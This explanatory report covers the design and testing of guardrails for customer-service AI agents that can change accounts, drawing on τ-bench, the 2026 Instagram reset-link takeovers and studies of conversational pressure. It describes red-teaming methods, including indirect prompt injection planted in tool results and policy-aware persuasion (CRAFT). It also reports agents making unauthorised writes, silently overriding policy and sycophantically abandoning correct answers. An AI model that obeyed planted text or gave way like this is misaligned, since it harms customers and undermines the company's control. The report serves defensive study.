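# Designing and testing guardrails for customer-service AI agents that can change user accounts

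## What an account-changing support agent is and what can go wrong

A customer-service AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that answers customers in a chat and can also act on their accounts. For example, it can cancel an order rather than just explain how to, as an older support chatbot would. Companies now use these agents to handle password resets, address changes, cancellations and refunds, which human staff used to do through an internal screen. A guardrail is any control that limits what the agent may read, say or do. Guardrails are hard to design largely because the agent takes requests in ordinary language from people the company cannot see.

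These agents are already in wide use. In March, Meta (2026) announced the worldwide rollout of a support assistant that can reset a Facebook user's password or update their profile settings, and said the same abilities would come to Instagram. At Airbnb, AI customer service resolved about 40% of all support issues without a human in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33% the quarter before, according to analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). That figure includes both questions answered and changes made, so the share of issues that involved a change must be lower. Airbnb customers can cancel a reservation or change its dates in the chat, according to a company statement reprinted in ShortTermRentalz's *Airbnb reports strong Q3 and further AI app integration*.

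### The parts, and one request passing through them

The worked examples use an invented online shop that sells household goods. Its agent has eight tools, which are functions the model can call. Read tools only look up information, while write tools change a record or, like the login reset, start the process of changing one.

| Tool of the invented shop | Kind | What a wrong call can do |
|---|---|---|
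| Look up account | read | Show one customer's details to somebody else |
| Look up order | read | Show what a customer bought and where it is going |
| Change delivery address | write | Send a parcel to the wrong door |
| Change e-mail address | write | Send later notices and login resets to the wrong person |
| Send login reset | write | Let in whoever controls the address on file |
| Cancel order | write | Leave a customer without the goods |
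| Issue refund | write | Pay out money the shop does not owe |
| Close account | write | Shut a customer out |

The invented shop also has a policy, a set of written rules on what the agent may do, for whom and when. The agent may act only on the account of the customer it is serving, and must ask for confirmation before making any change. It may cancel an order only before the parcel ships. It may give refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and only to the original means of payment.

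Suppose a customer of this shop writes that she no longer wants the lamp she ordered this morning. The agent's software combines the shop's instructions to the model, the policy, a description of each tool, and the conversation so far into one text, with her message at the end. From this text, the model produces either a reply or a tool call, which gives a tool's name and the values to run it with. Here it produces a call to look up the order. Ordinary software runs the lookup on the company's records and adds the result to the text: one lamp, paid by card, not yet shipped. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a reply asking whether she wants to cancel the whole order. She says yes. On its next run, the model produces a call to cancel the order. The software changes the record, and the model runs one last time to produce a message telling her the order is canceled.

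The model has no direct access to the records. It writes a request that another program carries out, so the company can check the request before it runs. The company's policy, the customer's claims and the results of lookups all reach the model as text in one stream. The company has good reason to trust its own policy more than a stranger's claim about who he is, but the text format doesn't enforce that difference.

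Identity should come from outside the stream. When a customer logs in, the login system ties the chat to an account, and that account is the session identity, whatever name she types. People who have lost access to their accounts are among those who most need support, but they have no session identity. By the time of its March announcement, Meta had begun offering its assistant to some users in the United States and Canada who could not log in.

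Companies can place a rule in the policy text, in a tool's code, or in both. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer-service test, includes code for a tool that exchanges items in a delivered order. The code checks that the order exists and has arrived, that the new items are in stock, and that the payment method belongs to the order's owner. It does not check that the owner is the person in the chat, or that this person agreed to the exchange. Those two rules appear only in the policy text, so they depend on the model following them.

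### Why a wrong change differs from a wrong answer

A wrong answer doesn't change the company's records, and a later message or a look at the account page can correct it. When an agent wrongly changes a record, other systems act on the change, such as a warehouse packing a parcel or a bank moving money. Correcting the mistake then takes a second change, which may not be possible. In τ-bench's shop, an agent can modify the items in a pending order only once and can't modify or cancel the order afterwards, so it can't correct a mistaken modification.

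A bad write may also produce no error message. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanGuard* that a tool call can succeed even when the policy forbids it. Software can easily check that a call is well formed, but whether the agent was permitted to make it can depend on the state of the order, what the agent did earlier, and what the customer has seen and approved. Many of the most harmful errors therefore go unreported by the software.

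Answers and account changes are not fully separate. The failures that Yao and colleagues describe include agents giving a wrong price, which might lead a customer to cancel or exchange something. A read tool can also do damage without changing anything, by showing a stranger someone's home address.

### Four failures and three adversaries

An agent can act for the wrong person. At the invented shop, someone who knows a customer's name and postcode asks for her next parcel to go to a new address, and the agent changes it. The adversary is an impostor, as in the Instagram account takeovers of 2026. The retail policy in τ-bench accepts an e-mail address, or a name and zip code, as proof of identity. That is good enough for a simulation in which every customer is genuine, but knowing these details is weak evidence of owning an account in a live shop, where many other people know them.

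An agent can act on the right person's account and still break the policy. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer who insists on cancelling an order that has already shipped, when the agent should refuse and offer a return. This adversary is the real customer, so he would pass any identity check. They describe him as wanting a particular thing the rules don't allow, rather than wanting to disrupt the system, so they count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action. If the agent gets confused and does nothing, the attack has failed, even though the agent has performed badly.

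An agent can obey text that a third party has planted. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document, a support ticket or a tool result. In an indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider who never has to enter the chat. Sankar and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for an ordinary exchange. A tool result contains a planted instruction, and the agent puts the price difference on the attacker's gift card without asking her. At the invented shop, the text might be in an order's gift note, which the order lookup returns with the rest of the order. Checking the customer's identity or her request would find nothing wrong, because she is honest and her request is reasonable.

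An agent can also simply make a mistake. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange call per order, so the agent has to include both items in that call. OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the other. In another task, a customer wanted the agent to correct a wrong address on all his orders, but the agent stopped after checking one order. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail failures that were the agent's fault. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong value or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it had taken the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it had done only part of what the customer asked.

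Better proof of identity helps against impostors but does little against other adversaries, so it matters which adversary a guardrail is meant to stop. One person can also be two kinds of adversary at once. An impostor may ask for a refund that even the real customer isn't entitled to, and either the impostor or the real customer may type a direct prompt injection.

Agents can also take unauthorised actions when nobody is attacking them. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, on simulated customer-service tasks that contained no attacks. They placed a gate between the models and the tools, which is software outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call before it runs. The gate blocked 1,702 calls. Of these, 268 concerned a record that the customer did not own and 338 were writes that the customer had not confirmed, with some calls in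 both groups. The total overstates the danger because 551 of the calls were invalid in form, nearly all of them attempts by telecom agents to operate the customer's own phone. When the same models ran without the gate, at least 33 forbidden calls went through and changed records.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the published evidence on such agents comes from two simulations by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The earlier one, τ-bench (tau, for "tool-agent-user"), dates from June 2024 and has two settings. One is a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 115 tasks and seven write tools. The other is an airline with 50 tasks, six write tools and more complex rules about fares, baggage and compensation.

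In each task a second language model plays the customer, working from a script that the agent cannot see. One script describes a customer who wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The policy permits a return or an exchange on a delivered order, not both, and the script has her prefer whichever saves more money and ask for the sum in each case. Yao and colleagues wrote and rewrote the scripts until only one final state of the database could be right. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with that goal state and searches the agent's messages for the required facts, here the two sums. The score is a product,

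r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent passes only if the records and the information are both correct. The conversation itself can take any course.

This makes scoring quick and takes human opinion out of it, but it misses some policy violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that issues the return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and can still get full marks. The comparison also doesn't detect an agent looking into another customer's account, because reading leaves the database unchanged. According to Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in grading or specification. Nakash and colleagues also object that the simulated customer is cooperative. In some scripts the customer asks for things the policy forbids, but does not scheme to get them. A good score is therefore mainly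 evidence of how well an agent avoids honest mistakes and follows rules when nobody pushes very hard.

Success on τ-bench's retail tasks is weaker evidence of rule-following than success on its airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the retail tasks, so most of its retail successes came from using the tools in a common-sense way.

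τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the final figure is the average over tasks. Three successes in four runs give a pass^1 of 3/4, a pass^2 of 3/6 and a pass^4 of zero. GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% in retail and a pass^8 below 25%. The second number is closer to what a company cares about, since many customers will bring the same problem and each of them gets one attempt.

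*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the two settings and added a telecom company, where the simulated customer also has tools. A customer whose mobile data has stopped working may have to switch off airplane mode on a mock phone that the agent cannot access. The agent has six write tools and seven read tools, and the customer has fifteen of each. A telecom task counts as solved if the final state passes certain tests, such as whether the phone has service. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, and 18 percentage points more when it controlled all the tools itself, so a good part of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer through the steps.

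The early scores are now out of date. In tests that Sankar and colleagues ran in 2026, a small 9-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 84.9% of τ²-bench tasks without a gate. Sierra has since added tests of voice agents and of agents that must find their rules in company documents. Victor Barres reported that the best score on the document test rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May.

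## What went wrong with Instagram's support assistant in 2026

In the spring of 2026, outsiders used Instagram's AI support tool to reset other people's passwords and got into as many as 20,225 accounts. The case is unusually well documented because Instagram's owner, Meta, explained it in letters to state attorneys general, and reporters saw some of the company's internal documents.

### From launch to shutdown

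Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of the support assistant, starting on Facebook. Meta rolled the assistant out worldwide on 19 March 2026. Misuse began on 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register of breaches reported by companies. Meta discovered the misuse on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the misuse publicly on 1 June, and Meta notified the states on 5 June.

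Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the letter to Nebraska, describes the fault. People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask the tool, High Touch Support, to e-mail them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account, but it failed to compare them properly and sent links to other addresses. Anyone who received such a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone.

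The starting date is less certain than the rest. MacRumors (2026) relayed a claim by 404 Media that hackers had known of the flaw since March. Isaac and Tan (2026) put the hackers' discovery in May in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times report based on internal Meta documents. Meta's starting date of 17 April is consistent with the March claim, since hackers could have known of the flaw before using it, but not with a discovery in May.

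The figure of 20,225 comes from Maine's register. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper bound, because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. The national total is an upper bound for the same reason, but only on accounts that fit Meta's conditions. It would not include any misuse that Meta failed to find.

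Isaac and Tan reported a larger number, roughly 34,000 accounts affected, of which 20,000 were breached. More than 3,500 of the accounts lost their user names. Isaac and Tan did not explain what happened to the other 14,000, but they may be accounts where somebody reset the password but couldn't log in. Meta could not determine what the intruders had read, but they had access to direct messages, birth dates and phone numbers. The best-known victim, the Obama White House account, may not belong in the count. Meta confirmed that hackers had taken it over but disputed that they had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

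### Was the assistant talked into it?

Most early reports blamed the assistant's willingness to help. 404 Media reported in its headline that the hackers "simply" asked for access. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. Experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* called the attack prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift blamed the design more: "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls."

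These people relied on the hackers' videos and the victims' complaints because Meta had declined to give Reuters any details. Two days after the Reuters analysis, Meta told the states that the tool had "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in "a separate code path". Its spokesman Andy Stone also said that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

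The strongest outside evidence comes from TechCrunch reporters, who confirmed that a verification code had reached the outside inbox shown in a hackers' video, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*. This proves that Instagram sent a message to the wrong place, but it doesn't show whether a model made a bad decision or ordinary software skipped a comparison.

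By their own account, the hackers needed very little persuasion to get the assistant to reset a password. The assistant was built to handle requests for reset links, and an honest customer who was locked out would make the same request. The model may not have broken any instruction, so "prompt injection" is a doubtful label, since it implies that the attacker's text displaced the company's instructions.

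Meta's account better explains why a plain request was enough. It would also explain the scale, because software without a check lets every such request through, while a model that has to be persuaded may refuse some. The scale is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Meta has not published how many attempts failed.

Meta also had a reason to blame ordinary code, because it was promoting AI support and a bug is less embarrassing than an assistant that strangers can manipulate. Even if the assistant "functioned as intended", that may not mean much. If Meta intended the assistant to pass along whatever address the user typed, and other software to check it, then the assistant did its part, but the system as a whole still sent reset links to strangers.

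Outsiders can't determine exactly what went wrong without the conversation logs, the assistant's instructions and the faulty code. They don't know whether Meta told the model to compare the addresses, whether the model could see the address on file, or whether it ever refused a suspicious request. They also don't know whether the e-mail address on the account changed, as the hackers told 404 Media, or whether the system only sent the link elsewhere, as Meta described.

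Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter for designing a guardrail. Even if the model was easy to deceive, code that compared the requested address with the trusted record (a fact taken from the company's own systems, not from the chat) would have stopped the link. If the model did nothing wrong, the lack of that comparison was the whole failure. A model that was harder to deceive might have stopped some of the resets, but a working comparison would have stopped every reset of the kind Meta described.

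### What two-factor authentication did

Early reports conflict with Meta's letter about two-factor authentication. Meta told the states that intruders could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the hackers had bypassed it entirely. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that they were able to complete it.

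Meta's version is more likely, because the hackers who released the video told their own audience the same thing, as KrebsOnSecurity reported, and they had no reason to understate what they could do. The reset may have caused the confusion. A code or link sent by e-mail looks like a second factor, but it only proves control of the inbox that receives it, and here the system had chosen the wrong inbox.

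The figure of 20,225 is not evidence for or against two-factor authentication having protected accounts, because Meta left accounts that had it out of the count.

Two-factor authentication helped because the login system required the second factor separately, after the faulty reset. But it was optional, so it protected only owners who had turned it on before the attack. It also didn't protect the password itself, so even those owners could presumably find that a stranger had reset their password, and would then need support themselves.

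### Meta's remedies and what followed

On the day of discovery, Meta removed the faulty code path from its live systems and cancelled every unused reset link it had produced. Otherwise, anyone holding one of those links could still have taken over an account. Meta then put all potentially affected accounts behind a security checkpoint that required users to prove their identity, and told those users to reset their passwords. Maine's register lists 19 June as the date for notifying users.

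The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that users were still losing accounts on 2 June, a day after Stone had said the problem was fixed, and that members of the hackers' channels claimed the method still worked. Some of those users may have been late to notice an earlier takeover, and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to exaggerate. No published evidence shows whether the fix was incomplete.

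Meta promised the states that it would repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and that it would review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. It gave no relaunch date. Isaac and Tan report that the company decided internally to leave all its products on and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. The chat may be the same tool that Meta told the states it had disabled, but the names differ and Meta has not publicly connected them.

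No lawsuit over the incident appears to have surfaced by early December 2026. The closest thing to regulatory action is an agreement about a different problem. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 28 April, a month before Meta found the flaw, after many users complained that they could not recover their accounts or get an answer to their appeals. In its *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta agreed, among other things, to make the recovery route for hacked accounts easier to find. The commissioner suspended the investigation in return, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

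The Canadian complaints matter to the design of a fix because they are largely about false refusals, in which a guardrail blocks a legitimate request. Instagram's tool let strangers into accounts while real owners were complaining that they could not get back into theirs. Meta could have prevented the takeovers by refusing all resets through support, but that would have blocked more legitimate requests.

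### Which check should have stopped the change, and where

The check that failed was a comparison of two addresses, which needs no AI. Meta's phrase "a separate code path" suggests that password resets could reach the same result by several routes, and that at least one of them lacked a working check. Meta said it would repair the check at the entry point to Instagram's recovery process. That covers only requests made through that entry point, whereas a check inside the service that sends the reset links would cover every route, including any added later.

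In a weak version of the invented shop's login reset tool, the model supplies both an account and an email address, and the software sends the reset link to that address. The shop's policy requires the two to match, but only the model checks that they do. In a better version, the software looks up the address on file and refuses the call if the model has supplied a different one. A still safer version has no address field. The model can only request a reset, and the software sends the link to the address on file, so neither a customer's trick nor a model's mistake can redirect it.

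*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, applies the same idea to identity in a simulated utility company. The agent collects an account number, a name and one further detail, and a verification tool checks whether they match. No account tool works until they do, and after three failures the caller cannot try again. Once the caller is verified, the tools act on the verified account, whatever account number the model supplies. Some rules still depend on the model, such as confirming an e-mail address before turning on paperless billing.

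Checking that the address matches the one on file would not solve account recovery, though. Some people are locked out because they have lost access to their old inbox, and the check would correctly block a link to a new one. If a thief has already replaced the address on file, the thief would pass the check and the real owner would fail it. Owners in both situations need another way to prove who they are. In December 2025 Meta described two possibilities, an optional selfie video and recognition of a familiar device. How much proof each type of change should require is a question for identity standards.

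Missing authorization is a common fault in other kinds of agents too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reviews 11 security cases and classes seven as failures of identity or authorization, in which the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something that no authorized person had requested. The collection is small, and several cases involve coding agents or tampered software packages, so it can't show how often support agents fail this way. Reuters mentioned a case closer to customer service, in which an attacker tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, though nobody lost control of an account.

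### Why the tests missed it

Meta did not explain this in its letter. The necessary test is to request a reset with an address that isn't on the account and confirm that no message goes out.

Meta may have tested the assistant separately from the software behind it. With a stand-in for the reset service, the conversation could look perfect while the real service sent links to the wrong people. Or perhaps all the test customers were honest, as they are in τ-bench, where an agent with Instagram's flaw could get a perfect score. A code change after launch may also have introduced the fault. The misuse began four weeks after the March rollout, which fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with hackers taking four weeks to find a fault that was there from the start.

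Each possible cause would call for a different fix. Testing the assistant together with the real reset service would address the first, and adding impostors to the tests would address the second. If a later update introduced the fault, testing before launch would have missed it, and Meta would have needed to retest after each change to any of the software involved.

Requests for access to someone else's account are an old problem in account recovery, and checking the address on file is an ordinary defence against them. An employee quoted by Isaac and Tan wrote to colleagues that "adversarial attack vectors are always adapting", which is true in general but a poor explanation for this failure.

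Meta was also aware of the general danger. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. It found that Meta's annual report of January 2026 already listed prompt injection and errors by AI agents as risks. Although such a broad warning satisfies a disclosure rule, an engineer can't use it to work out which comparison to test.

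### Why detection took six weeks

The misuse lasted 44 days by Meta's dates. The 20,225 accounts average out to about 460 a day, though the daily number probably varied. MacRumors reported that takeovers increased once the method became public, so there may have been much less to notice in April.

Still, Meta should have had the evidence from the first day. For each wrongful reset, its systems could hold both the address on the account and the address that received the link. A routine count of resets where the two differed should have stayed at zero, and even one case would have been worth investigating. Such a count has to run separately from the check it monitors, or the same bug can disable both.

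Meta was developing more sophisticated monitoring, and in its March announcement it described an early test in which AI prevented a takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a password change and profile edits. The company has not said whether that system monitored resets made through the support tool. If it did, it may have treated a reset from Meta's own tool as a sign that the real owner had returned.

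The usual measures of success could also hide the problem. A support team that counts completed recoveries will count a takeover as one, because in both cases somebody asks for help, receives a link and logs in. Meta reported in December 2025 that its success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30%. The takeovers did not inflate that figure, because this misuse had not yet begun, but a similar figure for April or May 2026 would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the people recovering accounts were their owners.

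Meta has not said what alerted it to the problem. KrebsOnSecurity reported that word of the method began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the problem, and intruders defaced prominent accounts that weekend. Public attention therefore probably exposed the problem, rather than an internal alarm. Complaints from earlier victims might have exposed it sooner, but people who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to report the problem to a human.

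## How conversational pressure gets round written instructions

When no software enforces a rule, a customer can try to talk the agent out of it. The invented shop gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery. Suppose that rule appears only in the policy text, and the refund tool issues any refund the model requests. A customer whose lamp arrived 40 days ago then only has to persuade the agent to call the tool. The shop could lose the money even if all its software worked as designed, whereas Instagram's reset service had a bug.

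### Why a model's instructions are open to argument

The company's instructions and the customer's claims reach the model in one stream of text, although chat software labels the parts. The instructions usually go in a system message and the customer's words in user messages, and developers train models to give the system message priority. This ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, is a learned tendency and doesn't block a user's message the way a login system blocks a wrong password.

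Models differ in how readily they follow the user when the user's instructions conflict with the system message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on such conflicts. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference which message carried an instruction. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which kept to the system's rules in 84.6% of such conflicts on average. Compliance was lowest for rules about which tools a model may call, which is a concern for agents whose tools change accounts. Each test contained a single user message, so the figure doesn't cover a customer who keeps arguing.

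The order of the messages matters too. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave conflicting instructions to 14 open-weight models and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model usually followed the later instructions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy. Most of the conflicts were over harmless choices, such as how to name a field in a file, and a model might reasonably treat the later instruction as an update. These results therefore don't predict how often an agent would pay a forbidden refund. The models mentioned the conflict or hedged in fewer than 3% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict, so a company reading the replies would rarely learn that the model had overridden its policy.

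Training also makes models more likely to agree with users. Developers commonly ask people to compare replies, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs, according to earlier work summarised in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026). Training on these preferences therefore rewards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The support role adds to the pressure to give way, because the agent's job is to help and a refusal looks like a failure to do so.

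Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, suggest that this conflict between serving the user and respecting outside rules may explain the violations they observed. This is plausible, but it doesn't predict which models will break rules. In their tests of twelve models, neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how the models were trained indicated which would follow a rule.

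### IBM's CRAFT study

Nakash and colleagues at IBM Research produced the best-known measurement of this weakness in customer service in June 2025. They built CRAFT, a system of language-model agents that together play a customer who wants something the policy forbids. CRAFT uses the policy to choose its arguments. The researchers tested it against five models on 20 airline and 30 retail cases adapted from τ-bench, with four attempts at each case. They published the work that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

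The table compares CRAFT with simpler attackers, including a stock jailbreak, a ready-made text meant to make any model drop its rules. It gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the forbidden result occurs, for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the airline cases. There were 20 cases with four attempts at each, making 80 conversations.

| Simulated customer | Attack success rate | Conversations out of 80 |
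|---|---|---|
| Policy-aware pressure (CRAFT) | 70.0% | 56 |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 40 |
| Ordinary simulated customer | 42.5% | 34 |
| Stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 28 |

The third row is at least as troubling as the first, because an agent that breaks its policy for an ordinary customer in four conversations out of ten isn't following the policy reliably, and exploiting this takes no special skill. Knowledge of the policy raised that rate by 27.5 percentage points. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since only six conversations separate the ordinary customer from the emotional one or from the jailbreak. Four attempts at the same case are also likely to turn out alike, so the 80 conversations provide less information than 80 separate cases would.

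The retail rates were much lower. The attacks broke 2 of the 30 cases (6.7%) in one configuration and 14 (46.7%) in another, even though one success in four attempts was enough to count a case as broken. The retail rule was to authenticate the customer first. An agent can follow that rule at a fixed point in every conversation, before the customer has said much, whereas the airline's rules on fares and compensation depend on details that the customer can dispute.

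*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), a later study, supports this explanation. It tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank, and all of them handled the identity-check cases correctly every time. But neither study varied the type of rule while holding everything else constant, so something else about the retail cases may have made them harder to attack.

CRAFT's 70% applies only to customers who try to get a forbidden refund or cancellation. The study didn't measure how many people try, so the figure doesn't estimate how many customers of a live airline would get one. Real customers can usually read a returns page but not the agent's internal instructions, so most would know less than CRAFT's simulated customers did, although a patient one could learn something from each refusal. Customers simulated by language models, as CRAFT's were, are usually too cooperative, a fault that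 *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". CRAFT avoids that fault, but its customer pursues one forbidden goal without tiring or giving up, which may be just as unrepresentative. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is also several generations old now.

### The kinds of pressure

Customers put pressure on an agent in three broad ways. They state something untrue about the order or the rules, leave out a fact that would trigger a rule, or keep asking after a refusal.

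False premises and omissions mislead the agent about the facts of a case, so a lookup can sometimes defeat them. In the invented shop, the agent can check the lamp's delivery date in the order record instead of relying on the customer's word, but the record doesn't show whether the lamp arrived broken. A lookup may not help against persistence, because the agent may give in even when it already has all the facts.

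*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how fairly recent models respond to a persistent user. One language model played a user who sincerely believed something false and kept challenging the tested model for up to 25 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Each challenge responded to the previous answer. A third model judged whether the tested model had endorsed the false claim as its own view. A human checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 88.

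Within five turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave way on 25% of the 100 false claims and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51%, with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in between. Within 25 turns, the rates ranged from 65% to 97%. These figures include two to eight claims per model for which the model did not state the correct fact even in its first answer. The five-turn figures are probably more relevant to a support chat.

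The same models resisted longer when the user pressed them to endorse a stereotype, giving way in 20% to 62% of cases within 25 turns. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models specifically against endorsing stereotypes, but not to defend ordinary facts against a stubborn user. If so, models may give way on company policy more readily than on stereotypes, as they do on ordinary facts. The invented shop's 30-day limit, for example, appears only in the model's instructions, and no developer has trained the model to defend it. However, their tests included no company policy or tools, so the rates may not apply to an agent with clear written rules.

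A model can abandon a correct answer after the user contradicts it just once. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and then had the user disagree with each answer. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. Only asking whether they were sure changed 4% to 11% of answers. These results deserve less weight than the others because the task is so hard that some models did little better than guessing, and a model that is unsure has some reason to listen to the user. The figures are also inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of trials went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3.

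The studies disagree about which appeals work best. In *SPINE*, the model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic and 25.6% for appeals to credibility. This is only an association, because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

Okamoto and colleagues found that urgency was the most effective form of pressure. Their agent advised employees on purchases, and its instructions mentioned an environmental regulation that made the lawful suppliers nearly twice as expensive. When an employee cited a deadline, each of the twelve models recommended a lawful supplier in at most 9% of runs. Claims of personal authority were less effective, perhaps because models identify them as challenges to the rules.

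That result comes from the conditions that most favour an attacker. The instructions described the regulation without telling anyone to obey it, and added that the fine was small and unlikely. Even without pressure, Grok 4.1 Fast complied with the regulation in only 8% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 10%, so the deadline's effect is clearer in Llama 4 Maverick, which fell from 68% to zero. The agent also advised a company's own staff, which is quite different from serving strangers. Still, ordinary customers can be in a hurry, so a company can't treat urgency as a sign of an attack.

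Models that give in to pressure can usually still identify the rule. Some of the models in *SPINE* produce a visible reasoning trace before they answer. Of the traces that Tang and colleagues examined from the moment a model gave in, 50% to 89% still contained the correct position. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations, and in 96% of them the agent mentioned the regulation but recommended against it.

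### Defences written into the prompt

The simplest response is to write better instructions. Nakash and colleagues tested three such defences against CRAFT. One told the model that the policy ranked above anything the user said, another repeated the whole policy, and the third repeated only the part relevant to the request. Even with the best of them, CRAFT succeeded at least once in four attempts in over 80% of cases. This figure can't be compared directly with the 70% of single attempts that succeeded against GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that the defences made matters worse. The four-attempt figure still matters because a customer who can open a new chat after each refusal also gets several attempts.

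Repeating a rule helps a model that has overlooked it. Repetition may have done so little here because many of the 2025 models had noticed the rule but gave it too little weight, if the later findings also apply to them. Repeating only the relevant part of the policy also depends on selecting that part correctly. In one version of Huyut's bank, the models had to search for the policy instead of receiving all of it. They broke rules in 17.1% of conversations when the search returned no relevant section, compared with 10.3% when it returned one.

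Telling the model that the policy outranks the user deals more directly with how much weight it gives each, and on newer models this sometimes works well. Okamoto and colleagues added an instruction to follow all laws and regulations regardless of what the user asked. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure, with no fine or a small one, this raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. When the pressure was a deadline, the instruction restored full compliance in Qwen 3.5 Flash, but three other models stayed at zero. McCauley and colleagues likewise found that stricter wording helped some models and not others. An instruction that works on one model may therefore fail on another, so a company has to test again when it changes models.

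The wording of the rule in the instructions made a large difference. When told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied in every run without pressure. The other two complied in 96% and 83% of runs. When the models were told only that a regulation existed, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine alongside the requirement reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model began to weigh the fine against the savings. Each figure comes from 25 runs or fewer, so small differences mean little, but this drop is too large to dismiss.

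The invented shop's instructions should say "refuse refunds requested more than 30 days after delivery" and leave out any remark that late refunds cost the shop very little. A clear command is worth including because it takes no extra effort, but the model still weighs it against other text, and the refund tool would still issue a late refund if a customer's pressure led the model to request one.

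### Newer models and agents that can act

Newer models generally resist pressure better. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in short scenes where a user insisted, pleaded or grew angry over four turns. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave way less often, with a correlation of about −0.65 in one set of scenes and −0.69 in another. Capability and release date are so closely correlated that the study can't separate their effects.

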